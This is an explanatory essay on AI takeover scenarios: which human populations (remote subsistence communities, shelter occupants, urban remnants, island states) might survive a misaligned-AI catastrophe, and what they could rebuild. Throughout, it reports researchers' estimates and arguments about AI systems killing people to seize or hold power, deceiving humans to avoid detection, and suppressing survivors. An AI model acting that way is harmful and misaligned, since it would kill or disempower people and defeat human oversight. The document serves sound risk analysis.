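# Which human populations would survive an AI catastrophe, and what they could rebuild

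## The question and the ideas it rests on

In the scenarios that worry many researchers, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions could kill most of humanity without killing everyone. People's chances of survival would be affected by where they live, how they get their food, whether they have a shelter to go to, and what the AI systems are trying to achieve.

The people most likely to survive a catastrophe may not be the ones best able to rebuild. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, expect that if civilization fails, the survivors could be mainly subsistence farmers, hunters and gatherers, who already supply their own food and water. Many of them, now among the world's poorest people, might then be among the best off. But Baum and colleagues also think these survivors would be less likely to carry on the scientific habits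 of mind that some historians credit for the industrial revolution. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, has the same worry about isolated peoples. They know how to live without modern infrastructure, and most disasters would be unlikely to kill all of them, but they may be badly placed to re-establish an industrial society.

Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that a hundred people cannot run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. A tiny group of survivors would therefore have to start by hunting and gathering, grow in number until simple farming worked, and return to industry only once there were enough farmers living close enough together. Their machines would soon break down, and most of what they read in books would have little practical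 use. He suggests stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools. Hanson and Beckstead disagree less than they appear to, because Hanson is asking who could get through the early stages and Beckstead is asking who could bring back industry. Perhaps no single group is good at both.

For any of this to matter, people have to differ in how well they withstand the catastrophe. Hanson compares two simple models. Let T be the population beforehand, S the severity of the event (the deaths it would cause if the supply of people were unlimited) and D the deaths that actually follow. In the first model D equals S until S reaches T, at which point everyone is dead. People differ so little in resistance that an event leaves either a great many alive or nobody, and there is hardly ever a small remnant to ask about. In the second model

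1/D = 1/S + 1/T.

When S is far below T, D is close to S, so small disasters look the same as before. When S is far above T, roughly T²/S people survive, so an event twice as severe leaves half as many survivors instead of none. Hanson attributes this long tail to differences in factors such as distance, stored wealth, health and military strength.

He had wars, earthquakes and plagues in mind. Unlike an earthquake, capable AI systems could search for survivors, which would bring the situation closer to the first model again. Beckstead therefore classes runaway AI, along with alien invasion, as "overkill", because such forces would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors, whether or not they were in a refuge. That seems right for an AI that aims to kill everyone and has the power to do it. It doesn't cover the cases that would leave survivors, in which AI systems fail partway,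 stop once humans can no longer threaten them, or have some slight reason to keep people alive.

### Staying alive, keeping a civilization, keeping control

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines an *AI takeover* as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power from humans, whether or not many people die. Systems are "misaligned" if they go egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls them. Power that AI systems acquire by trading with humans doesn't count if they largely honour the deals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the looser, more familiar phrase "loss of control" for any scenario in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

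In an *AI catastrophe*, AI systems kill a large share of humanity, whether or not a takeover succeeds. A takeover might kill almost nobody, and Redwood Research notes that failed attempts could kill many people. Survivors of a failed attempt can rebuild whatever they are able to, but if the takeover succeeds, they can rebuild only what the AI systems in charge permit.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish possible outcomes that public debate tends to conflate. They describe the state of the world along three dimensions: whether humans are biologically alive, how much civilizational capacity they have, and how much meaningful agency they keep. They define agency as a practical ability to shape the goals that matter, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates.

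*Extinction* is the worst case on the first dimension, and means that no living humans remain. An event that killed billions would not count if anyone survived, even if the survivors were too old to have children and humanity then died with them. Some forecasting studies use a slightly broader definition that counts fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an argument for extinction has to explain how everyone would die, given that people live all over the planet, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and can in some cases adapt. A process that wrecks the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everybody else.

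*Civilizational collapse* is the worldwide failure of industrial food, water, power, transport and government for many months or longer. If a few hundred people were living by fishing and gardening on a remote island, with no power station running anywhere on Earth, they would have survived the collapse of industrial civilization. Baum and colleagues point out that small populations have persisted on such islands for many generations, though they doubt that such a population could avoid a terminal disaster for thousands of years. A collapse can also be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki call a collapse "irreversible" only if the conditions for restoring enough civilizational capacity have gone for good. Failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied collapse for the Forethought Foundation, separates the question of whether technology would stagnate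 indefinitely from whether everyone would die in the short term.

People can also stay alive, and even comfortable, while losing control of the future. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minority of humans accept two artificial general intelligences as their government, a world war follows, and the minority wins with the AI systems' help. The survivors lead pleasant, entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AI systems whose job is to placate them. They no longer have the power to investigate security matters, so they don't notice that the economy is coming to need them less and less. Once it no longer needs them, the AI systems harvest the biosphere, including humans, for building material and fuel. The scenario is invented, but it illustrates how a population that is large and contented just after a takeover may not survive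 in the long run.

Sienicki and Sienicki call the lasting version of this condition permanent disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises Bales's earlier division of the ways it could come about. AI systems could actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get the things they want (incapacitation), or come to play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). A band of foragers whom the AI systems ignored might suffer only disenfranchisement, and might not know it. If a failed takeover destroyed the power grids along with the AI systems that ran on them, the survivors would be hungry and poor but under nobody's control.

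These outcomes overlap, so the chances of avoiding them don't combine simply. Q_bio, Q_civ and Q_agency are the probabilities of avoiding extinction, permanent loss of civilization and permanent disempowerment once a hazardous process is under way. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the three to get the chance of avoiding all of them, since that assumes they are independent, which they almost certainly aren't in a takeover. An AI might spare people because it held all the power and had nothing to fear from them, and that same power would keep them disempowered.

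### Who might be left

Remote subsistence communities get most of their food from their own farming, herding, fishing, hunting or gathering, and they live far from the places a war or an epidemic would hit first. Their skills already suit a world without industry, but it is unclear whether they could move beyond subsistence or would want to.

People in shelters include those in government and private bunkers, submarine crews, and the inhabitants of any *refuge*, a place built or kept so that the people in it survive a global catastrophe and help with recovery. They may have food, tools, seeds and reference books, but some bunkers and submarines would lack the mix of men and women that a new population needs.

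Urban remnants are scattered survivors of industrial society who have no working supply systems. They come from cities, suburbs and mechanised farming areas. At first they would live on leftover stocks. The writer Lewis Dartnell calls this time the grace period, and they would have about that long to learn to feed themselves.

Research on refuges adds another group of possible survivors, the people of island states that keep functioning. Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* examines existing islands as places to survive a social collapse or a threat to human existence. *Pandemic refuges* (2022), by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, applies the idea to whole countries. It cites China and Australia in the first two years of COVID-19 as evidence that refuges on this scale are politically viable and can protect a population. A country that survived an AI catastrophe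 this way would still have its government, hospitals and engineers. It would need to maintain a level of technology that the other groups would have to regain.

### From the AI's motive to what people rebuild

Which of these groups survives depends first on the AI systems' goals. Redwood Research gives three main reasons why people would die in a takeover: killing many of them may make it easier to seize or hold power, industrial expansion afterwards may destroy what they live on, or the systems may actively aim to kill them. Systems that only need to break organised resistance could limit their attacks to armies, governments and large cities. Systems that strip the planet for materials would eventually reach a remote mountain valley, even if they had no goal involving the people there.

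Who survives also depends on the means of the catastrophe. Baum and colleagues observe that pandemics leave buildings and machinery intact and may have little effect on remote islands and uncontacted inland peoples, while a nuclear war would probably destroy cities in the targeted countries. But a pathogen that would otherwise miss isolated peoples could reach them if an attacker wanted to kill everyone. Beckstead, writing about engineered pandemics, imagines a madman with this motive who flies over isolated peoples with something like a crop-duster to infect them.

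Small groups of survivors on different continents can't have children with one another, so a worldwide headcount is little help in judging whether any one group exceeds the minimum viable population, the smallest group likely to persist for a stated time despite inbreeding and chance deaths. What a survivor can help rebuild also depends on who else survives. Hanson remarks that a nuclear engineer's abilities may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one, because almost every skill or tool gets its value from the other skills and tools nearby.

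Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step in a sequence like this needs its own evidence. A strong case that an AI would release a pathogen does not help us judge whether the people who escaped infection could smelt iron.

### The ladder of recovery

"Recovery" is a vague term unless it specifies the level of technology to be regained. Technology can be roughly divided into five levels: foraging, farming, pre-industrial crafts and trade, industry, and electronics.

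At the lowest level, people hunt, fish and gather wild food. In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) counts a society as early farming once people stay in one place for most of the year, such as in a small village with some huts and a few fields. His example of the next level is medieval England, with a state, a clear hierarchy, control over large areas of land and slow technical progress. He judges whether a society is industrial by the share of its workers in agriculture. Pre-industrial societies typically had 50 to 80 per cent of their people working the land, and the share drops as each farmer becomes able to feed many others. His scheme ends with today's industrial society. Electronics is a useful extra level, because a society that can build steam engines is still a long way from making a computer chip.

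The levels come in this order because industry depends on farming. Farming produces the surplus that feeds people who do other work. It also brings more people into contact. Hanson reckons that a hunter-gatherer might meet no more than a few hundred people in a lifetime, while a farmer could meet and trade with many thousands. More contact lets each person specialise more narrowly, and industry needs a great deal of specialisation. According to an essay in the magazine Aeon, groups and institutions, rather than individuals, increasingly hold the knowledge that modern society depends on. If so, the upper levels could be lost even if many individual experts survived.

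Survivors would not go through quite the same stages of development as their ancestors. Baum and colleagues expect them to find refined metal in the ruins and far better crops than early farmers had, but to find the cheapest and most accessible fossil fuels gone. They could be at two stages at once, for example digging fields by hand with blades cut from old cars.

Not everyone would want to climb the ladder, either. A reader of Jehn's essay objected that it assumes all societies develop in one direction, when some have resisted doing so. The objection has some force here. Baum and colleagues suggest that survivors might blame industry for the catastrophe and reject it, and people whom machines had nearly wiped out would easily reach that conclusion. The ladder measures what a group can make, not how well its members live.

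### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, or any other event that killed most of humanity and left the rest to rebuild. Recovery from global catastrophes of any kind has also had little study. In *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, Maher and Baum (2013) argued that most research on these catastrophes dealt with preventing them and neglected the survivors.

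The available evidence is indirect. Archaeologists and historians can trace how past societies grew and shrank, geneticists can estimate how few people founded populations that lasted, and there are records of real bunkers, isolated peoples and closed borders. The historical evidence is limited. For the step from foraging to farming, Jehn has to estimate population from radiocarbon dates, then use the length of past population slumps as a stand-in for how long the step takes. He calls the result an educated guess. For the step to industry, the only case is Britain, from which industry spread to the rest of the world.

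ÓhÉigeartaigh writes in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that it is hard to put firm probabilities on human extinction because some of the relevant events are extremely rare, some are unprecedented, and some involve several interacting dangers. An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented and could easily involve several dangers at once. For unprecedented developments, he says, researchers rely mainly on experts' subjective judgement and must "fumble in the dark with what we have".

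Using evidence from pandemics or nuclear war also assumes that, for a given severity, the aftermath of a catastrophe is likely to be broadly similar whatever caused it. Baum and colleagues state this assumption openly, and GCRI treats the aftermath of many different catastrophes as a single topic on much the same grounds. The assumption is probably about right for a failed AI takeover. It fits a successful one less well, because the cause would still be present. Epidemics end and the soot from a nuclear war eventually settles, but AI systems that held all the power could keep watching the survivors for centuries and stop their recovery at whatever point it began to get in the way.

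## Why an AI would kill, spare or ignore the survivors

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, guesses that if an AI takeover succeeded, it would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction and would, in expectation, kill about half of the people now alive. The second figure is an average over all the ways a takeover could go, not a forecast that half of humanity would survive. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, but he shows most of his working, so readers can fairly easily see where they would reach a different answer.

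He counts the outcome as extinction if the takeover has killed every human within 300 years. He also uses "death" more broadly than usual, to include cases where an AI scans people's brains into a computer against their will, or rewires them into very different people who might still be physically alive.

### Three routes to mass death

Killing people can help an AI win power or keep it. Greenblatt thinks weaker systems are more likely to do this, because a strong one could be confident of winning anyway. If a takeover left the AI without full control and humans still posed a slight threat, killing most of them might improve its odds. The more rogue systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from a pandemic. But an AI might also want human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to spare people. Greenblatt guesses that, in cases where industrial expansion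 doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself kills 25 per cent of people in expectation, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Greenblatt thinks an AI's industrial expansion, which might go as far as boiling the oceans, would by default kill everyone still alive. But keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose only well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

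Some AI systems might want people dead. Humans feature heavily in training, so an AI could develop strange preferences about them. It could also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, and gives it an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction.

A very small wish to keep people alive could prevent the deaths from expansion, because sparing them would mean giving up only about a billionth of what the AI hoped to gain. It wouldn't stop an AI from killing to win. If sparing people cut the AI's chance of victory by one percentage point, the AI would give up about a hundredth of what it hoped to gain, which is ten million times as much. Such a small wish also wouldn't do much against an active wish to kill, since it would have to outweigh that wish.

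Even against expansion a small motive can fail. An impatient AI might care a great deal about losing a month. Several AI systems racing one another might each be unable to afford the delay. Or the AI might never get round to it, in the way that human organisations rarely attend to tiny priorities unconnected with their main business. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85 per cent, and the chance that it fails for reasons like these at 20 per cent:

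0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

He rounds this to 70 per cent. There is also perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people, which cuts the failure rate from 20 to about 15 per cent. Some AI systems might also not want to expand quickly. Together, these estimates leave roughly a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction. To get expected deaths from expansion, he adds to those 15 points another 7 for the other cases where most people die and 7 for cases where fewer do, for a total of about 30 per cent.

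The chances of extinction add up to 15 + 4 + 5 = 24 per cent, or about a quarter. In the remaining three quarters of cases, he guesses that 35 per cent of people die from all causes. That adds 0.75 × 0.35, or 26 points, and brings a person's total chance of dying to about 50 per cent. He doesn't derive the 35 per cent, but a rough check supports it. Suppose a person has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the expansion, a 75 per cent chance of surviving the takeover, and about a 94 per cent chance of not meeting an AI that wants them dead. If these are independent, the person's chance of surviving all three dangers is about 49 per cent.

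The result depends most on the guess that an AI has an 85 per cent chance of caring at least a little. One reader of the notes, who shares many of Greenblatt's intuitions, puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent in the same calculation, with the lower failure rate, raises the chance of mass death from expansion from about a quarter to about 87 per cent.

Rebuilding matters most in cases where most people die but some survive. Greenblatt gave rough figures for these in an earlier comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He came to think that, given a takeover, the AI would have perhaps a 40 per cent chance of killing more than half of humanity and a 20 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent. That leaves a 20 per cent chance of it killing between half and 99 per cent, with about 80 million to four billion survivors.

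### Nearly nobody or nearly everybody

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects an outcome much closer to all or nothing. He gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions. These figures include futures without a takeover, so the 29 per cent isn't comparable with Greenblatt's 25. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50.

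Levin's figures are consistent if a takeover has a 37 per cent chance (29 plus 8) and the middle outcomes kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4)/37 is about 0.89. On that reading, he gives almost no weight to an AI that takes over and kills hardly anyone, which Greenblatt considers quite possible. The chance of a middle outcome rises from 8 per cent overall to about 22 per cent (8/37) once a takeover has happened, which is close to Greenblatt's 20 per cent, though Levin's range is wider. They mostly disagree about whether the rest of the probability belongs to the mildest outcomes or the deadliest.

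Levin's first argument is that people would fight back. For an AI's expansion to kill billions as collateral damage, humans would have to lose all their power almost at once, and the AI would need an odd balance of preferences. It would have to care enough about people to disempower them without killing them, which would probably take more resources, but not enough to avoid boiling the oceans around them. He thinks it more likely that people would see what was coming and resist desperately. Either they would win early, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. This argument is good for armies and governments but weaker for a few hundred people fishing from a remote atoll, who might never learn that there was anything to resist.

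He also argues that defences fail all at once. Hospitals and drug factories limit deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can jump more than tenfold. An army can shield civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then the massacres start. Power grids and supply chains protect people in a similar way. But subsistence communities never had most of this protection, so the argument applies to them only if the AI or its weapons also reach them.

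Levin compares an AI catastrophe to an airliner accident. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around a third or half of the passengers. A plane can crash at many speeds and angles, but only a narrow range of them would kill about half the people on board. Levin thinks that, similarly, only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity. He adds that military power quickly overshoots that range, since within a few decades of Hiroshima people could have destroyed city centres tens of thousands of times over.

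Passengers on an airliner are all in one place and hit the ground together, whereas humanity is spread over a planet, and some people need a power grid to stay alive while others live without one. In Hanson's terms, the analogy assumes the model in which people hardly differ in their resistance, and whether that model fits is in dispute. Unlike a crash, an AI could also stop once it had broken human resistance, or go back for the people it missed. Levin's two peaks look about right if it goes back, but if it stops, there could be a long tail of survivors in the places it had no reason to visit.

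Levin gives another reason to doubt that an AI would carefully weigh whether to spare people. When current AI systems defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or openly malicious persona, and a rogue superintelligence might be similarly unhinged. Such an AI would be less likely to notice how few resources it needs to keep people alive, but also more likely to bungle an attempt to kill them all.

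### Too remote to bother with

Forecasters who have argued in detail about extinction from AI tend to raise remote peoples early. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on shorter-range questions) and 89 experts debated such risks in teams. According to a later summary of the AI results by the institute and Rose Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 0.38 per cent chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, the tournament's definition of extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12 and 3 per cent.

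These probabilities are also unconditional, and much of the gap between the groups comes from how likely they thought dangerous AI was. The ratio of each group's median for extinction to its median for catastrophe is more useful here. It is about 18 per cent for the superforecasters and 25 per cent for the experts. This is only a rough conditional probability, but both groups seem to have expected most AI catastrophes to leave more than 5,000 survivors.

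One team of forecasters put the population of the Sahara at two million and that of uncontacted peoples at about ten thousand, and remarked that 5,000 is an incredibly small number. Another thought that even an AI bent on turning the world into paperclips was unlikely to search every small island and jungle village. A third compared people living tribal lives in Papua New Guinea to raccoons, arguing that they would pose no threat and an AI would have no reason to hunt them down. Some forecasters answered that an AI might kill such people without hunting them, by cooling the planet to suit its computers or removing oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding.

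The forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so their absolute numbers are badly dated. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AI that can substitute for human labour across the board) arrived by 2070. The experts who answered went from 2 to 6 per cent. The argument about remote peoples has aged better because it depends more on geography and motive than on dates, but it remains unsettled. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes a later project that brought sceptical and worried forecasters together, reports that one of their main disagreements was whether killing all living humans would stay difficult for an advanced AI.

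### Whether anyone lasts

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, on AISafety.info, a site run by specialists and volunteers, answers the tournament's argument. It accepts that an AI might not target people in remote places, but warns that side effects could still kill them. Blast radius limits the damage from a nuclear explosion and antibodies limit a pandemic, but an AI economy that kept doubling would stop growing only when it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. Well before then, it might cover the Earth's surface with power plants and data centres, scorch it with waste heat, or capture all the Sun's light.

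Soares gives a second motive for getting rid of humans, which even an AI with nothing against them would have. Humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that rival might be a real danger to the first. He thinks taking people apart for materials would be easier than watching them forever.

An AI might take the Earth's sunlight even if it had the rest of the solar system to mine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), considers an AI that encloses the Sun in solar collectors. To leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight, it would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. That is like asking a man with $170 billion for $77. He can easily afford it, but that alone is no reason for him to pay. People also could not count on buying the sunlight. The law of comparative advantage shows that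 a weaker party can gain from trade, but it assumes that the weaker party goes on existing. A stronger party may prefer to take someone's land or sunlight when doing so is worth more than their labour.

Yudkowsky agrees with Greenblatt that keeping people alive would take relatively few resources. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. They disagree about whether the AI would want to use any energy for that purpose.

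The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares's essay, thinks an AI would probably spare humanity. He estimates that doing so would take between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of what humanity earns is about $100 a year, and human societies spend more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. If an AI's preferences are as messy as ours, he argues, some of them will probably concern the civilization that made it. He worries more about AI systems fighting one another, because a few days' head start could then win one of them a much larger share of all resources. Even so, he puts the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50 per cent than to 99.

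Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI would have to care in the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that humans who want to preserve nature might still remove its parasites. An AI that liked having people around might alter them too, or store their brains as software, or decide that all living things count about equally and build a paradise for nematodes. Even a billionth of the galaxies an AI could reach may be whole galaxies, and an AI with a slight preference for a world with people in it might still want those galaxies more. Greenblatt's argument needs an AI that will give up a small fraction of its wealth however large that wealth is. Many people behave like that, but it isn't clear that AI systems would.

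The narrow version of the no-survivors argument seems sound: an AI that has complete control, wants to expand and doesn't care about people at all would eventually leave nobody alive. But all of those conditions have to hold. AISafety.info itself allows that people could survive if the AI were stopped partway, and that they might if it cared just a little, perhaps because of a deal. Soares says he can't confidently rule out a small future for humanity somewhere, such as in an alien zoo. Even if all the conditions hold, it's unclear how long people in a remote valley would have before the factories arrived.

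### What the AI is doing afterwards

For survivors, the most important fact is what the AI is doing now. It may be keeping some of them, suppressing any attempt to rebuild, or ignoring them, or it may have stopped working.

People whom an AI keeps might be safe and well fed, but they'd have little to rebuild with. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight wish to preserve humans might put them in shelters and boil the oceans anyway. They would then depend on machines they didn't control for air and food, and would die if the machines failed. The AI would also choose whom to shelter, and it might take whoever was easiest to collect, in which case skills such as fishing or metalwork wouldn't help anyone get in. Such a population might not last. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that even with a gradual transition and a fairly nice superintelligence, most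 biological humans would die out, or turn into something else, over roughly 10 to 80 years.

An AI that still needed human labour would keep different people alive, such as power station crews, miners and chip factory workers. They would be unusually well equipped to restore industry if the AI later failed, but they would lose their protection as soon as robots could do their jobs.

Under suppression, an AI would let people live but keep their technology below some limit. Soares doubts that an AI would bother with the surveillance this would require. Another commenter on his essay disagrees, and thinks that several superintelligent police for every human would use few resources compared with the food the humans ate. If so, survivors could farm, and perhaps run forges and sailing ships. The limit would depend on what the AI considered a threat, and survivors might have to exceed it to find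 out what it was. An AI guarding only against a rival AI might allow steam engines and forbid computers, while one guarding against sabotage might forbid explosives or radio.

If the AI ignores people and the planet stays habitable, survivors can start to rebuild by farming, trading and salvaging metal, as they would after any other catastrophe. But the AI might not ignore them forever. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, the AI builds factories and solar panels around the human population for about three months, then finds people too much of an impediment and releases biological weapons. Drones kill the last survivors in bunkers and submarines. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that killing nearly everyone with biological weapons is far less certain than the scenario suggests. His objection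 doesn't address the earlier step, in which an AI stops ignoring people because they have got in its way.

Survivors could also draw the AI's attention by rebuilding. AISafety.info reports the forecasters' view that remote populations would pose no threat, but adds that this holds at least while they aren't rebuilding civilization. A village with ploughs would not endanger a superintelligence, but a country with electronics might. If the AI ignored them, survivors could plausibly recover farming and pre-industrial crafts, and perhaps early industry, though the risk of drawing its attention would rise at each stage. They would get further if the AI left to gather resources in space. But Greenblatt points out that when several AI systems hold power, fast expansion will happen even if only some of them aim for it, unless the others coordinate or fight to prevent it.

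A full recovery is most plausible if the AI has stopped working. Survivors would then be limited by their own numbers, skills and surroundings, much as they would be after a nuclear war. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, describes a scenario in which an American AI takes control of the country's defences in May 2030, a Chinese AI responds within twelve hours, and the two destroy each other. People aren't directly harmed, but almost all advanced technology stops working, which puts them back in the seventeenth century overnight. This comparison understates the difficulty, because most people today lack the skills that people in the seventeenth century used to live without modern technology.

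An AI could also destroy itself by killing the people it depends on. AI Impacts, a research group, raised this objection to the idea that a surprise attack might suddenly kill everyone. AI systems need electricity from a grid, and people run the power stations. If those people died, the grid would fail and the AI would shut down. A pathogen it had released might keep spreading, but the AI could no longer hunt down survivors.

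How long this remains true depends on when AI becomes what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she defines this as AI joined to enough mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep itself running and growing without human labour. If a plague killed everybody, such a system would repair its own power stations and keep running. An AI might need much less than this. Computer chips and solar panels can last for decades, so a system with a few clumsy robots could scavenge them from empty houses and data centres while it slowly built something better.

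A competent AI would presumably see the danger of attacking while it still needed people, and would wait until it didn't. A self-defeating attack is therefore most likely from a system that is rushed, confused or afraid of a rival, and it becomes less likely as robots take over more of the work. Such an attack would leave the survivors with most of the world's power stations undamaged but hardly anyone who knew how to run them.

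## Which populations each means of killing would reach

The means of killing would affect what the survivors had to work with as well as who they were.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. It does not consider whether an AI would try. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it. Vermeer describes the work in his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

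They concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running with no people to maintain it

They thought the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The AI's need to run without people matters most to survivors, because Vermeer expects that a collapse of society would still leave people alive, and the AI would have to keep acting afterwards to kill them.

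Most of what follows concerns attacks that would fall short of extinction.

### Nuclear war and the famine after it

Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. People are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would also put less material into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons under existing constraints. By contrast, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health thinks nuclear conflict could make humans extinct by 2100, according to Lay's *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity*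 (2026).

Most of the deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities would spread through the upper atmosphere and block sunlight around the world for years. According to the Nuclear Famine Project, a website that publishes results from climate, crop and fishery models, a war between India and Pakistan that put 27 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere would kill 97 million people in the explosions and leave 1.4 billion without food by the end of the second year. A war centred on the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes would kill 360 million in the explosions and leave 5.3 billion without food by the same point. The models use the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so even the larger war would leave enough food for about 1.4 billion people.

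Food losses would differ greatly by region. In the second year after the India–Pakistan war, if trade had stopped and farmers kept their livestock as usual, Russia would have 83 per cent fewer food calories than in 2010, China 64 per cent fewer and the United States 62 per cent fewer. India would have only 2 per cent fewer, because the cooling does less harm to farming at low latitudes. That figure excludes damage from the bombs. After the larger war, Russia, China and the United States would each lose about 99 per cent of their calories and India 67 per cent.

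Pearls and Irritations' *Ice age conditions after even “limited” nuclear war would starve billions* reports that Canada would lose 96 per cent of its main food crops after the India–Pakistan war and more than 99 per cent after the larger one, while Australia would lose 7 and 24 per cent. Even a warm country could run short of food. Inquirer's *Nuclear war* gives a worst case for the Philippines of 43.5 million deaths from starvation, nearly half the country's 2010 population.

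Some of the modellers' assumptions make these figures too high, namely that international trade in food would stop and that farmers wouldn't switch to hardier crops or to foods that need little light, such as mushrooms. Others make them too low. For the headline totals of people without food, the modellers assumed that each country would keep as many people as possible alive by giving some people 1,911 kilocalories a day and the rest nothing, and that half of the grain livestock now eat would go to people. The models also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would be severe almost anywhere.

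How people respond could matter as much as the cold. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* cites work by Rivers and colleagues in 2024, which found that continued trade, rapid adaptation and food aid might prevent many or even all of the famine deaths. It also cites later work by Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, who found that trade would suffer badly even after a smaller war. A successful response looks even less likely after an AI catastrophe, because governments would have to organise the largest relief effort in history, perhaps over communications that an AI had broken or could use to deceive them.

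Scientists also disagree about the soot. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Reisner and colleagues expect fires to produce and spread much less of it, which would make the cooling milder. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds that the fires and their emissions, along with the human response, are the largest sources of uncertainty. Estimates of deaths range from none to the whole of humanity, according to the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Toon thinks environmental change and social breakdown could together kill about ten times as many people as the blasts. A United Nations panel is now updating the scientific assessment, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). Until it reports, the differences between regions are probably more reliable than the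 totals.

Distance from the targets gives only limited protection. A reindeer herder in northern Siberia could live hundreds of kilometres from the nearest explosion and still face some of the worst cooling. Self-sufficiency protects people from a halt in trade, but not from frost in the growing season. Subsistence communities in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere would have the best chances, though some depend on monsoon rains that the cooling would weaken. Ultraviolet light is a smaller danger. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates more than 75,000 extra skin-cancer deaths in some cases, far fewer than the deaths from famine.

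*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on which parts of the world would best withstand various global catastrophes. The Southern Hemisphere does well in a nuclear war because its oceans moderate the cooling and none of its countries has nuclear weapons, so fewer of them are likely targets. Its water supplies should also hold up better, since deeper frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of about 25°N. If an AI chose the targets, the oceans would still moderate the cooling, but there would be no reason to expect the AI to respect human alliances. A neutral South American country that is fairly safe from a war between Russia and the United States would be much less safe from an attacker that wanted to disable every industrial country.

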